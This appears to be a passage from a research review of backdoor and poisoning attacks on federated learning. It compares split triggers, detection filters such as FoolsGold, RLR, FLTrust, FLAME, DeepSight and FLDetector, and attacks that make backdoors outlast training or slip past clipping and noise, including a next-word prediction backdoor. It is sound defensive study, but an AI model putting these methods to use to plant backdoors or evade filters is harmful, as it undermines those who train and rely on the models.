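The four bars in the original attack lie within a few pixels of each other. Splitting began to help when Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the move raised the split attack's ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points, to about 72%, but raised the full trigger's by only 2.3 points. The split attack also beat the full trigger in every seed with a second network, on greyscale versions of the photographs (the source of the +18.5), and on traffic signs, where the gain was at most 2.6 points.

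Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their tests, pieces in the corners gave a low ASR on all three image data sets. They suggested that a convolutional network, whose units each cover a small neighbourhood, could not recognise such a scattered pattern as one trigger. Their tests used one enlarged update per attacker, while the later study used ordinary updates over 200 rounds with random selection. The later study also found that corner pieces did worse, by about 63 points, on the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, but it did not repeat that test with more passes. The corner layout changes both the distance between the pieces and their closeness to the edge of the image, so it is unclear which produced the later study's gain.

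### What a model learns from the pieces

Xie and colleagues illustrated their attack with an image of the digit 4. Adding any one of the trigger's four bars left the classifier's answer unchanged, but adding all four changed it to a 2. The example suggests that the model has learned a composite trigger, which works only when all the pieces are present.

Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the ASR for all 15 possible selections of one or more pieces. Write $\mathrm{ASR}(S)$ for the success rate when the attacker stamps only the pieces in $S$. They would say that a model needs all four pieces if

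$$\mathrm{ASR}(\{1,2,3,4\}) \ge 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ASR}(S) \le 0.2 \ \text{ for every smaller } S .$$

No model met this condition. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. One piece alone reached an ASR of 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and in none of the 60 trained by four attackers with the full trigger. Stamping the whole trigger still worked better than stamping the best piece, but the median gain in models trained on pieces was only 13.2 points.

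The training loss may explain this. A client that stamps only the first bar trains its model to detect that bar, and the other clients do the same with their own bars. Averaging the updates combines four detectors that all lead to the label "2", and the full trigger activates all of them. When a client trains on the full trigger, its model can use all 16 pixels as evidence, and one bar then provides only part of it.

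This would also explain why scattering the pieces need not weaken the attack. If each piece works as a trigger on its own, the network doesn't have to recognise the four as one pattern.

### Defences tested only on the full trigger

A defence that lowers the attack success rate of the full trigger could leave a single piece working, and testing only the full trigger would miss this. Lian and colleagues checked for this with Neural Cleanse, which repairs a finished model. It searches for a small patch that pushes every image towards one label, then retrains the model on correctly labelled images that carry the patch.

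None of the 30 repaired CIFAR-10 models showed the worst case, in which the full trigger is lost but a piece keeps an ASR of 50% or more. But with one of the networks, the average ASR after the repair was 19.0% for the full trigger and 23.3% for the best piece, so the usual test would have somewhat understated the remaining backdoor. The layout made a larger difference. With the trigger in the corners, the split backdoor kept an ASR of 58.4% after the repair, compared with 35.4% for the full trigger. Before the repair, the gap was only 7 points.

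Splitting did not help against defences that work during training. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum and the later filters FLAME and FLTrust held the split attack to 3.0–8.8%, compared with 9.4–27.7% when the same attackers used the full trigger. Norm clipping with noise stopped neither attack; the split one reached 60.7% and the full-trigger one 71.5%. These results count against the claim that pieces are harder to detect, but they are not conclusive, because Lian and colleagues did not repeat the original tests of RFA and FoolsGold and ran the defences only with the compact layout, in which the split attack is weaker.

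Many defence papers use DBA as a standard test. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that use it, eleven on defences and four on attacks, all from major security and machine-learning conferences. None tested individual pieces of the trigger. Four did not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not say whether the server selected those clients at random or in every round. Only one deliberately included the same number of attackers using the full trigger, and it did not present them as a comparison with DBA.

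The fifteen papers are not a complete survey, but they include the original papers on FLAME, DeepSight and Robust Learning Rate, which later studies often use as baselines. The FLAME and DeepSight papers are among the four that don't report the number of attackers. In the other eleven, the share of malicious clients ranges from 1% to 60%. The number of attackers strongly affects the ASR, so "robust against DBA" can mean very different things in different papers.

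Lian and colleagues tested only patch triggers in image classifiers trained with FedAvg, not semantic triggers, text or triggers that the attacker optimises. They also used only five seeds per comparison. If splitting made no difference, all five would still point the same way 6.25% of the time, so their agreement in one comparison falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for the resource effect is much stronger, because the effect appeared in every seed of all 30 comparisons. The evidence that corner pieces help comes from fewer tests, all exploratory.

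### Attackers with different target labels

The pieces of a split trigger can work together in one model because they all lead to the same label. Attackers who don't know about each other may want different labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Infighting in the Dark* that, with existing attack methods, two such attackers' backdoors could not work at the same time, and only the dominant attacker's had a high success rate.

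To find the cause, Li and colleagues examined the features the network computes just before it chooses a label. In these features, images with one trigger were close to images with the other, but far from ordinary images of either target class. Both attackers had used largely the same neurons, which the ordinary task hardly needs, but they needed those neurons to produce different values.

A backdoored network that labels a patched car "bird" has learned a separate route from the patch to the label, rather than learning to represent the car as a bird. A second attacker's route to another label may depend on the same neurons.

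Li and colleagues tested this explanation by designing triggers that make an image resemble the target class in the network's features. Attackers with different target labels then succeeded at the same time, with an average attack success rate above 97%. If the mere presence of several attackers had caused the conflict, changing the triggers should not have removed it.

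## Filters built to find backdoored updates, 2018 to 2022

Attackers who share a trigger and a target label strengthen the same backdoor in the global model, but their updates also tend to resemble each other. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, uses this resemblance to find them. By 2022, five more defences had followed, each based on a different sign of poisoning. Their designers tested them mostly against the attacks of the time, so the original results show what worked then.

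### Clients that are too alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are false identities that let one attacker join a system many times. In its opening experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of a different MNIST digit. Adding one sybil with 1s labelled as 7s made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and adding two raised this to 96.2%. Two sybils were enough to overpower the only honest client with correctly labelled 1s.

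Honest clients have different data, so their updates point in different directions, while sybils all push the model towards the same goal. FoolsGold compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of length. In each round the server takes five steps:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far.
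2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between these totals for every pair of clients, giving more weight to the output-layer weights that most affect the model's answers.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$. If $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, which protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
4. It gives each client the score $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all scores by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
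5. It replaces each score with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by the result.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to an honest client. The third step lowers the honest client's similarity to $0.2 \times 0.2/0.95 = 0.04$, so the scores are 0.96 for the honest client and 0.05 for each sybil. With $\kappa = 1$, the last two steps give the honest client a weight of 1 and each sybil a weight of 0. At this $\kappa$, the last step removes every client with a rescaled score below about 0.38 and gives full weight to every client above 0.62.

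FoolsGold stopped 990 sybils from making the classifier label ones as sevens in a system with ten honest clients. With five sybils and ten honest clients, it kept the attack's success rate below 1% on digits and on photographs of faces, however much the honest clients' data overlapped. Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients. Most of these attacks changed labels without a trigger. Fung and colleagues left the update history and the weighting of output-layer weights out of the main experiments and tested them separately.

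FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because it identifies attackers by the similarity of their updates. Fung and colleagues recommended combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum. They also found that attackers who know how FoolsGold works can coordinate to make their updates less alike, although they then need many more sybils.

FoolsGold added less than 1.5 seconds per run of the algorithm with 50 clients, which form 1,225 pairs. With 1,000 clients, there are almost 500,000 pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) lists this quadratic growth and the memory needed to store the models as limits on FoolsGold's use.

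### A vote on every weight

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, found that FoolsGold gives everyone nearly the same weight when honest clients have similar data. Their own defence, Robust Learning Rate or RLR, does not score clients at all. For each weight of the model, the server counts how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the two sides are too evenly matched, the server applies the average change in reverse. The learning rate for weight $i$ is

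$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta, \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the server chooses.

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a split of 6 to 4 gives $|6-4| = 2$, so the server reverses the change. A split of 7 to 3 gives 4, so the change stands. The table shows what happens to a weight that every honest client raises by 0.1 and every attacker lowers.

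| Honest clients and attackers | Each attacker sends | Average change | Change the server makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | −0.1 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 6 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| 7 and 3 | −0.1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 7 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the reversal moves the weight in the direction the attackers want. In the second row, the attackers dominate the average, so the reversal moves the weight against them. The last row shows that RLR may also need clipping, because the vote counts only signs but the server still applies an average that large values can dominate.

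RLR is most useful for weights that only the backdoor depends on. Honest clients have no common reason to raise or lower these weights, so their votes roughly cancel, and the attackers' votes alone don't reach the threshold. Ozdayi and colleagues therefore set $\theta$ above the number of attackers and no higher than the number of honest clients. With three attackers among ten clients, $\theta$ can be from 4 to 7. But at 7, three attackers can reverse a change that all seven honest clients vote for, because seven votes minus three is 4, which is below the threshold.

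The main test used Fashion-MNIST, divided evenly among the clients, of which 10% were malicious. The attackers stamped a plus sign on sandals and labelled them as sneakers. The final ASR was 100% under FedAvg, FoolsGold, the median, and clipping with noise, but 0% under RLR. Main accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 93.4% for FedAvg. In a non-IID test on handwritten digits, each of 3,383 writers was a client, and 1% of them took part in each round. RLR again reduced the ASR, from over 99% to 0%, but main accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.2%. (The appendix has some apparent slips. Its non-IID results for a square trigger repeat the IID figures exactly.)

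RLR reduces main accuracy more as the number of attackers grows. In an IID test with 40 clients, 40% of them malicious, RLR kept the ASR at 0%, but main accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 82.5%. RLR also slows training, so Ozdayi and colleagues tried switching it on only when the model was nearly finished. On Fashion-MNIST this removed an established backdoor within 83 rounds. On the non-IID digits, with $\theta = 7$, the ASR fell from 99% to 2% and then climbed back to 45%. With the threshold one vote higher, at $\theta = 8$, it ended at 1.4%.

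### A reference update from clean data

FoolsGold and RLR can compare clients only with one another. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server an update of its own for comparison. The server collects a small, clean set of labelled examples, by default 100, called the root dataset. In every round it trains the current model on these examples as a client would, which produces the server update $\Delta_0$. Each client then receives a trust score,

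$$T_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right),$$

which is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_k T_k \, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\, \Delta_k .$$

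For example, suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is $(1, 0)$. A client that sends $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a trust score of 0.8. A second client sends $(-3, 4)$, which has a cosine similarity of −0.6, so its score is zero and the server ignores it. A third sends $(6, 8)$, which has a score of 0.6. The server shrinks this update from length 10 to length 1 and averages it with the first, weighted by trust score, to get $(0.71, 0.69)$. If the third client is malicious, enlarging its update does not increase its influence, but the update still has 43% of the total weight.

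Cao and colleagues ran tests on five image data sets and one of smartphone sensor readings. On CIFAR-10, 20 of 100 clients used the 2018 bird trigger and multiplied their updates by 100. The attack success rate was 96% under both the median and the trimmed mean, 7% under Krum and 2% under FLTrust. The model misclassified 18% of ordinary images under FLTrust and 44% under Krum.

The undefended run in this test is a poor comparison. The ASR under FedAvg was 100%, but the model also misclassified 90% of ordinary images, the error rate expected if it gave all ten classes the same label. One client can offset the averaging over 100 clients by multiplying its update by 100. When twenty clients do this, their combined update is about twenty times too large, which probably ruined the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it. The comparison with the median and the trimmed mean is more informative,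 because the models trained with them still classified most ordinary images correctly.

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust. Even when 60% of clients used it, the error on MNIST stayed at 4%, the same as for FedAvg without an attack. But this attack was meant to lower accuracy in general, so the result is weaker evidence about a backdoor attack adapted to FLTrust.

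FLTrust still needs the clients' data. On a non-IID version of MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The paper's theorem bounds the distance to the best model for any number of attackers, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the server's examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound also grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $m$ is the number of server examples. For a million weights and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little for a large network.

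### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021; conference version 2022) did not expect a filter to catch every poisoned update, so their defence, *FLAME*, removes the most deviant updates and then weakens whatever gets through.

Earlier filters sorted clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removes many honest clients when nobody is attacking, and it can fail when attackers plant several different backdoors. FLAME uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of returned models. It requires a cluster to contain more than half of the models, so there can be only one cluster, which FLAME presumes to be honest.

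The server then clips the $L$ remaining updates to the median length $S_t$ of all the updates it received, including the rejected ones, averages them, and adds noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k} \min\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)\Delta_k + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \frac{S_t}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

If five updates have lengths of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 30, the bound is the median, 1.3. The server shortens the update of length 30 to 1.3, even if its direction looked normal, and also shortens the honest update of length 1.5. The bound adapts as honest updates shrink during training, which avoids the guesswork of the fixed bounds used by Sun and colleagues.

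In the first step, the pseudocode compares whole models, although the text often refers to updates, so two programmers could build different filters from the same paper. For example, if the global model has length 100 and two clients change it by perpendicular updates of length 1, the angle between the updates is 90 degrees, but the angle between the resulting models is less than one degree.

Filtering and clipping reduce the noise that FLAME needs. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues showed this on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of the 100 clients malicious. Noise alone brought the ASR to zero only at $\sigma = 0.10$, where main accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, $\sigma = 0.01$ was enough, and main accuracy was 100%.

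The theory behind the noise is weaker than these results. The paper treats a model with enough differential privacy as free of backdoors, and proves its claims about the noise only for linear models. The noise it adds may also be far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. With a clipping bound of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a $\sigma$ of 0.01 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 480.

In CIFAR-10 tests against attacks from 2018 to 2020, FLAME reduced the ASR from 81.9% to 0% for the 2018 attack that enlarges an update trained to look normal, from 93.8% to 3.2% for the split-trigger attack, and from 42.8% to 4.0% for the edge-case attack. Main accuracy in the first test was 91.9%, almost the same as without an attack, but in the edge-case test it fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

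The median also reduced the ASR of the first attack to 0%, but main accuracy was only 50.1%. Ozdayi and colleagues had measured an ASR of 100% under the median on Fashion-MNIST. The ASR under the same defence can thus range from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack, the data and the number of attackers.

In one test where poisoned models were hard to tell from honest ones, the attack success rate was 100% with FLAME's filter alone and 0% with the full defence. FLAME needs an honest majority. When exactly half of the clients were malicious, it accepted every model, and when more than half were, the cluster it presumed honest consisted mostly of attackers.

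### Traces of relabelling in the output layer

DeepSight (2022) looks for traces of the labels a client trained on. A classifier's output layer has one unit per class, and each unit adds a constant, called its bias, to the score for its class. With the usual training loss, one step at learning rate $\beta$ changes the bias for class $c$ by

$$\Delta b_c = \beta\,(q_c - p_c),$$

where $q_c$ is the share of images in the batch with the label $c$, and $p_c$ is the average probability that the model gave to $c$. If the model already predicts the labels well, the two nearly cancel. Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on 20 of 64 images from other classes and labels them "bird", and the model doesn't yet know the trigger. It still recognises cars as cars, so $q_c$ exceeds $p_c$ by about 0.31 for birds, and the bird bias rises accordingly. The other nine biases fall by about 0.035 each on average,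 in units of $\beta$.

DeepSight estimates how varied each client's labels were from the changes to the model's output layer. It marks a client as suspicious if only a few classes' parts of that layer changed. The server also feeds random inputs to the returned models and the global model and compares their outputs, because clients with similar labels shift these outputs in similar ways. It then groups clients whose output-layer changes and output shifts are similar, and rejects a whole group if too many of its members are suspicious. Finally, it clips the remaining updates.

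The server needs no real pictures for this, but it has to run every returned model many times. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on a later attack, describes a set-up with a threshold of one third and 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds, or 60,000 inputs per client in every round.

An honest client with photographs of only two kinds of animal also leaves a narrow trace. Grouping is meant to protect such clients, because a few suspicious clients in a mostly unsuspicious group do not trigger a rejection. The attacker's trace also fades once the global model labels most stamped images "bird", because $p_c$ then approaches $q_c$ and the attacker's training barely changes the bias.

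### Consistency from round to round

FLDetector (2022) compares each client with its own past. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes it as predicting a client's model from earlier models and flagging the client if the two differ strongly over several rounds. The prediction uses the fact that a gradient changes predictably when the weights move a little:

$$\hat g_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

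Here $g_k^{\,t-1}$ is the gradient that client $k$ sent last time, and $H_t$ is the server's estimate, from past rounds, of how quickly gradients change as the weights move. Suppose a client last sent 0.50 for some weight, the global weight has since fallen by 0.1, and $H_t$ is 2. The server then predicts a gradient of $0.50 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.30$. If the client sends 0.31, the error is only 0.01, but if it sends 0.90, the error is 0.60. The server averages each client's errors over recent rounds. If the clients then fall into two distinct groups, it removes the group with the larger errors.

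FLDetector needs no clean data, but it does need frequent updates from the same clients. With 100 clients and ten per round, a client returns about once every ten rounds, and the global model changes a good deal in between. In the 2018 Reddit set-up, with 83,293 clients and 100 per round, the average gap would be more than 800 rounds. If an attacker takes part only once, FLDetector has no earlier updates from that client to compare with the malicious one.

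### Labels or geometry

DeepSight depends on class labels, while the other five defences mainly use the directions, lengths and signs of the updates.

| Defence | Sign of poisoning | Use of class labels | What the server needs besides the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Clients push in the same direction | Indirect, through output-layer weights | Past updates of each client |
| RLR | Too little agreement on a weight | None | A threshold suited to the number of attackers |
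| FLTrust | Disagreement with the server's update | Only in the server's own training data | About 100 clean labelled examples |
| FLAME | Distance from the majority | None | An honest majority |
| DeepSight | Narrow range of labels | Direct | Random inputs and time to run every model |
| FLDetector | Inconsistency over rounds | None | Past updates and repeat participation |

RLR, FLAME and FLDetector treat an update as a list of numbers, so they can run on a model without classes. FLTrust can too, if the server has clean examples of the task. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce such data for next-word prediction. DeepSight would need a replacement for the per-class output units. FoolsGold's cosine similarity works on any weights, but for deep networks Fung and colleagues compared only the final layer, where each class has its own weights.

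Because it is general, a geometric filter can detect that an update is unusual but not why, so it can't distinguish a client that relabelled cars as birds from one whose images happen to show unusual cars.

### Honest clients that look suspicious

FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are similar, on the assumption that honest clients differ, while FLAME penalises updates that deviate from the majority, on the assumption that most clients agree. Consistent with this, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found that FoolsGold reduced the ASR to 0% on Reddit, where users write about very different things, but left it at 100% on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random selection of pictures. However, Fung and colleagues had reported that FoolsGold also worked when honest clients were similar to each other, so similarity alone may not explain its failure on CIFAR-10.

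Non-IID data are harder for defences that penalise deviation. On CIFAR-10 with very skewed data, FLAME's filter failed to find the poisoned models. Clipping and noise still kept the ASR at 0%, and main accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. However, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues took these measurements in a single round near the end of training. FLTrust gives a low score to an honest client whose data have little in common with the root dataset. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and attributes this to non-IID data.

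An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee one in every round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, attackers make up at least half of those picked in about one round in 1,500. If 30 are malicious, this happens in about 14% of rounds, and FLAME would fail in those rounds because it needs an honest majority. FoolsGold and FLTrust don't need an honest majority, but FoolsGold does need at least one honest client with data for every class.

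A small trusted data set, as in FLTrust, removes the need for an honest majority of clients. Such a set is easy to build for handwritten digits, which anyone can label. For hospital scans or private messages, the server may have no representative examples, which is often why federated learning is used. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, instead built a reference model from public data for heart recordings and activity recognition. This requires public data that is similar enough to the private data.

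Filters from 2024 to 2026 mostly build on the same signals. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) scores updates by the model's confidence and reports tests in which 25% to 75% of clients were malicious. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes SafeFL, which generates a data set for the server instead of requiring the server to collect one. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), on detecting backdoors in decentralised learning, cites newer filters that check how well the directions of updates align, infer the distribution of each client's data, or compare differences between parameters.

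### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so a filter can't pick out a bad one. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes the server can see every client's update. FLTrust needs the same access, and so do FLAME, DeepSight and FLDetector in their ordinary form. An operator who switches off secure aggregation to run one of these filters gains protection from malicious clients but exposes every client's update, and any private information in it, to the server.

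RLR is a partial exception. It needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and secure aggregation could supply both. But the server would also need proof that each client had sent genuine signs, because a malicious client could otherwise send 1,000 instead of 1 and have its vote counted a thousand times. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs for a similar problem with clipping.

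Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues proposed running FLAME with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. Separate servers would each hold a masked share of every update and work together to cluster and clip the updates. No single server could read an update unless the servers pooled their shares.

Such a computation takes much more work than secure aggregation, which mainly adds numbers. Cosine distances require multiplication, and in the usual protocols the servers must exchange messages each time they multiply two hidden numbers. FLAME compares all pairs of models. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and the paper's CIFAR-10 network has about 2.7 million weights, so a direct calculation takes about 13 billion private multiplications per round before clustering begins.

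## Longer-lasting and optimised triggers, 2022 to 2026

A filter can act only while the attacker is still sending updates. After the attacker leaves, further training by honest clients can weaken the backdoor, and in most early experiments it faded. From 2022 on, several papers proposed ways to make backdoors last longer, either by changing how the malicious client trains or by changing the trigger.

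### Why a fixed trigger fades

Honest clients have no pictures with the patch, so they never train the model to ignore it. The backdoor still fades, because a patched car contains evidence for two labels and honest training can change the strength of both. Suppose the wheels and windows add 6 to the score for "car" and the patch adds 8 to the score for "bird", so the model answers "bird". Further training on honest clients' car pictures might raise the 6 to 7. It also shifts weights that the patch detector depends on, which might lower the 8 to 6.5, and the model then answers "car".

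The network easily loses the association because it is arbitrary. It has memorised that one pattern means "bird", but nothing in the honest clients' data depends on that, whereas every picture of a car in their data reinforces the link between wheels and the label "car".

*Neurotoxin* describes how an attacker's change to a single weight can be lost. The attacker raises the weight, and honest clients may push it back down in any later round if the ordinary task uses it. If honest training removes 5% of the remaining change per round, half of the change is gone after 14 rounds. At 1% per round, this takes 69 rounds.

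In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested which of the honest clients' images affect how long a backdoor lasts. They replaced a CIFAR-10 model once with a backdoored one that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one class of images at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without car images and faded sooner without bird images, while removing other classes made little difference. Dai and Li suggest that honest bird images reintroduce the backdoor, presumably because the model represents the triggered cars and the birds in a similar way.

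A fixed pattern can also fade slowly. In another of their tests, the pixel pattern of Gu and colleagues, applied only to certain source classes, stayed above 50% success for 627 rounds. The attack used only one of the newer methods, a limit on the size of the attacker's update.

### Neurotoxin and Chameleon

Most of the length of an honest update comes from a small share of the weights. *Neurotoxin* keeps the attacker's changes out of those weights, so honest training disturbs the backdoor less. In a word-prediction test on Reddit posts, a backdoor triggered by one common word lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for ordinary poisoning. With a three-word trigger, the backdoor lasted 123 rounds, compared with 78. The server clipped updates in all these tests.

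The method is vulnerable to noise. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the backdoor's lifespan in one test fell from 70 rounds to 41, while that of the comparison attack fell only from 17 to 13. The backdoor depends on weights that honest clients leave alone, and the noise changes those too.

Most of the evidence in *Neurotoxin* comes from text data. In its main image tests, the attacker mislabelled unaltered pictures, including the rare planes and digits of the edge-case attack, so those tests provide little evidence about corner patches. The paper's definition of lifespan is also ambiguous. The prose counts up to the first round in which the success rate drops below the threshold, but the formula uses the last round in which it is above. The formula, which Dai and Li use, gives a longer lifespan when the success rate drops and then recovers, as it did for the car backdoors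 of 2018.

Their own attack, Chameleon, follows from their experiment with cars and birds. The malicious client trains the network's internal features so that triggered pictures lie closer to the target class and farther from their original class. Under norm clipping, the striped-wall backdoor stayed above 50% for 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three other attacks. For cars with racing stripes, the figures were 264 and 70 rounds.

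Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin depends on how skewed the clients' data are. For a CIFAR-100 backdoor triggered by bicycles on a black background, Chameleon lasted 661 rounds and Neurotoxin 112 when the data were mildly skewed ($\alpha = 0.9$). When the data were more skewed ($\alpha = 0.5$), they lasted 261 and 230 rounds. Adding older defences to the clipping also shortened Chameleon's lifespan at $\alpha = 0.9$, from 661 rounds to 102 with FLAME and to 72 with Krum.

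### Triggers shaped with the model

Neurotoxin and Chameleon do not change the trigger. In attacks that optimise it, the attacker takes the model the server has just sent and adjusts the trigger pattern until that model already tends to give the target label to inputs that contain it.

A trigger that works on the attacker's local model may still fail on the global model, because averaging changes the weights. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A3FL* with an earlier optimised trigger, which had a 100% success rate on the local model but a low one on the global model. They therefore optimised their trigger against both the current global model and a simulated copy trained to label triggered pictures correctly. The copy stands in for future honest training, which the attacker can't predict. Honest clients don't know the trigger, so their training should counter it less effectively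 than the simulated training does.

Zhang and colleagues report that A3FL lasted significantly longer than four earlier attacks, and that its success rate was up to ten times as high under the defences they tested. Where the difference was tenfold, the earlier attack had largely failed, since its success rate could have been at most 10%.

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate trigger for every picture. A second network takes in the picture and produces faint noise to add to it, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. On MNIST, changes below 0.01 are usually invisible. The attacker first trains the noise generator to fool a local model that is still clean, and sends the server only honest updates. In the second phase, the attacker trains the local model to give noisy pictures the target label, mostly by changing weights that honest clients rarely change, and gradually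 lowers the limit on the noise.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their attack, IBA, achieves high success rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and that its backdoor lasts longer than those of earlier attacks with artificial triggers, even with a single malicious client. A later comparison found that IBA had a 99% success rate without a defence but 21% against the FLAME defence.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

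Let $\delta$ be the trigger, $t$ the target label and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. Leaving out the part of the training that preserves ordinary accuracy, a fixed-pattern backdoor and a targeted adversarial example solve the same problem for different unknowns:

$$\text{backdoor:}\;\; \min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t\big), \qquad \text{adversarial example:}\;\; \min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

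With a fixed trigger, the attacker chooses $\delta$ first and then trains the model to respond to it, whereas an adversarial example uses a $\delta$ found by searching for one that already works on the unchanged model. An optimised trigger combines the search with the training. The first phase of IBA is an adversarial attack in the strict sense, because it fools a model that has not yet been poisoned.

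Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 objection therefore applies again: an attacker who can edit the picture doesn't need poisoning. Poisoning can still help by making the trigger work more reliably, with fainter noise, or on later versions of the model. IBA relies on this when it lowers its noise limit, since the model has to learn to respond to noise that becomes harder to detect. But part of the success rate may not be due to poisoning.

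Experimenters can measure how much of a trigger's success doesn't depend on poisoning by testing the same trigger on a model that no attacker has touched. If it works on 60% of pictures there and on 95% in the poisoned model, poisoning added only 35 percentage points. A filter that removed every malicious update would still leave a success rate of 60%, and it would look like a failure without the clean model for comparison.

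Comparison with a clean model also matters for durability. Training by honest clients gradually removes what the attacker taught the model, but ordinary training doesn't remove a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Some of an optimised trigger's long life may therefore come from a weakness the model already had. This is more likely with A3FL, which selects triggers that keep working on a model trained to resist them. These attacks can fairly be called backdoors, since they do change the model, but the backdoor's effect is only the increase in the trigger's success rate over its rate on a clean model.

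### Separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that fixed patterns and adversarial noise both tie the backdoor too closely to the main task, so honest updates dilute it. Their attack, EDBA, looks for the trigger that changes the model's output the most, whatever the output was before:

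$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_{x} d\big(f_\theta(x+T),\, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is large when the output scores with and without the trigger $T$ point in opposite directions. The attacker first maximises $d$, then minimises the training loss by training the model to give the target label to pictures with this trigger. The name "min-max" refers to these two steps.

Unlike A3FL, EDBA does not look for a trigger that resembles the target class, because the target label doesn't appear in its formula. It looks for a change to the input that moves the current model's output as far as possible. This is also a common way to make an untargeted adversarial example, which only has to cause some wrong answer, so EDBA is closer to the adversarial attacks it criticises than the paper suggests.

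In one test, one of 200 clients was malicious and poisoned every tenth round for 200 rounds. The success rate reached 95.7% on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. In a durability test under FLAME, the attackers left after 400 rounds, and the backdoor remained effective for over 1,000 more.

These results show that the attack is strong, but they do not show that separating the tasks is the reason. The paper states that defences such as FLAME easily degrade A3FL, Neurotoxin and IBA, but in its table only IBA collapses under FLAME, while A3FL and EDBA both reach 100% success. The fixed-patch comparison is also weak, because the patch attack's success rate was only 9.4% without any defence, so there was no working backdoor to stop. Yet in the durability test, the paper describes the patch backdoor as gradually declining under FLAME, where the table gives a success rate of only 9.3%.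 The two tests must have used different settings.

### Sunglasses and blue caps

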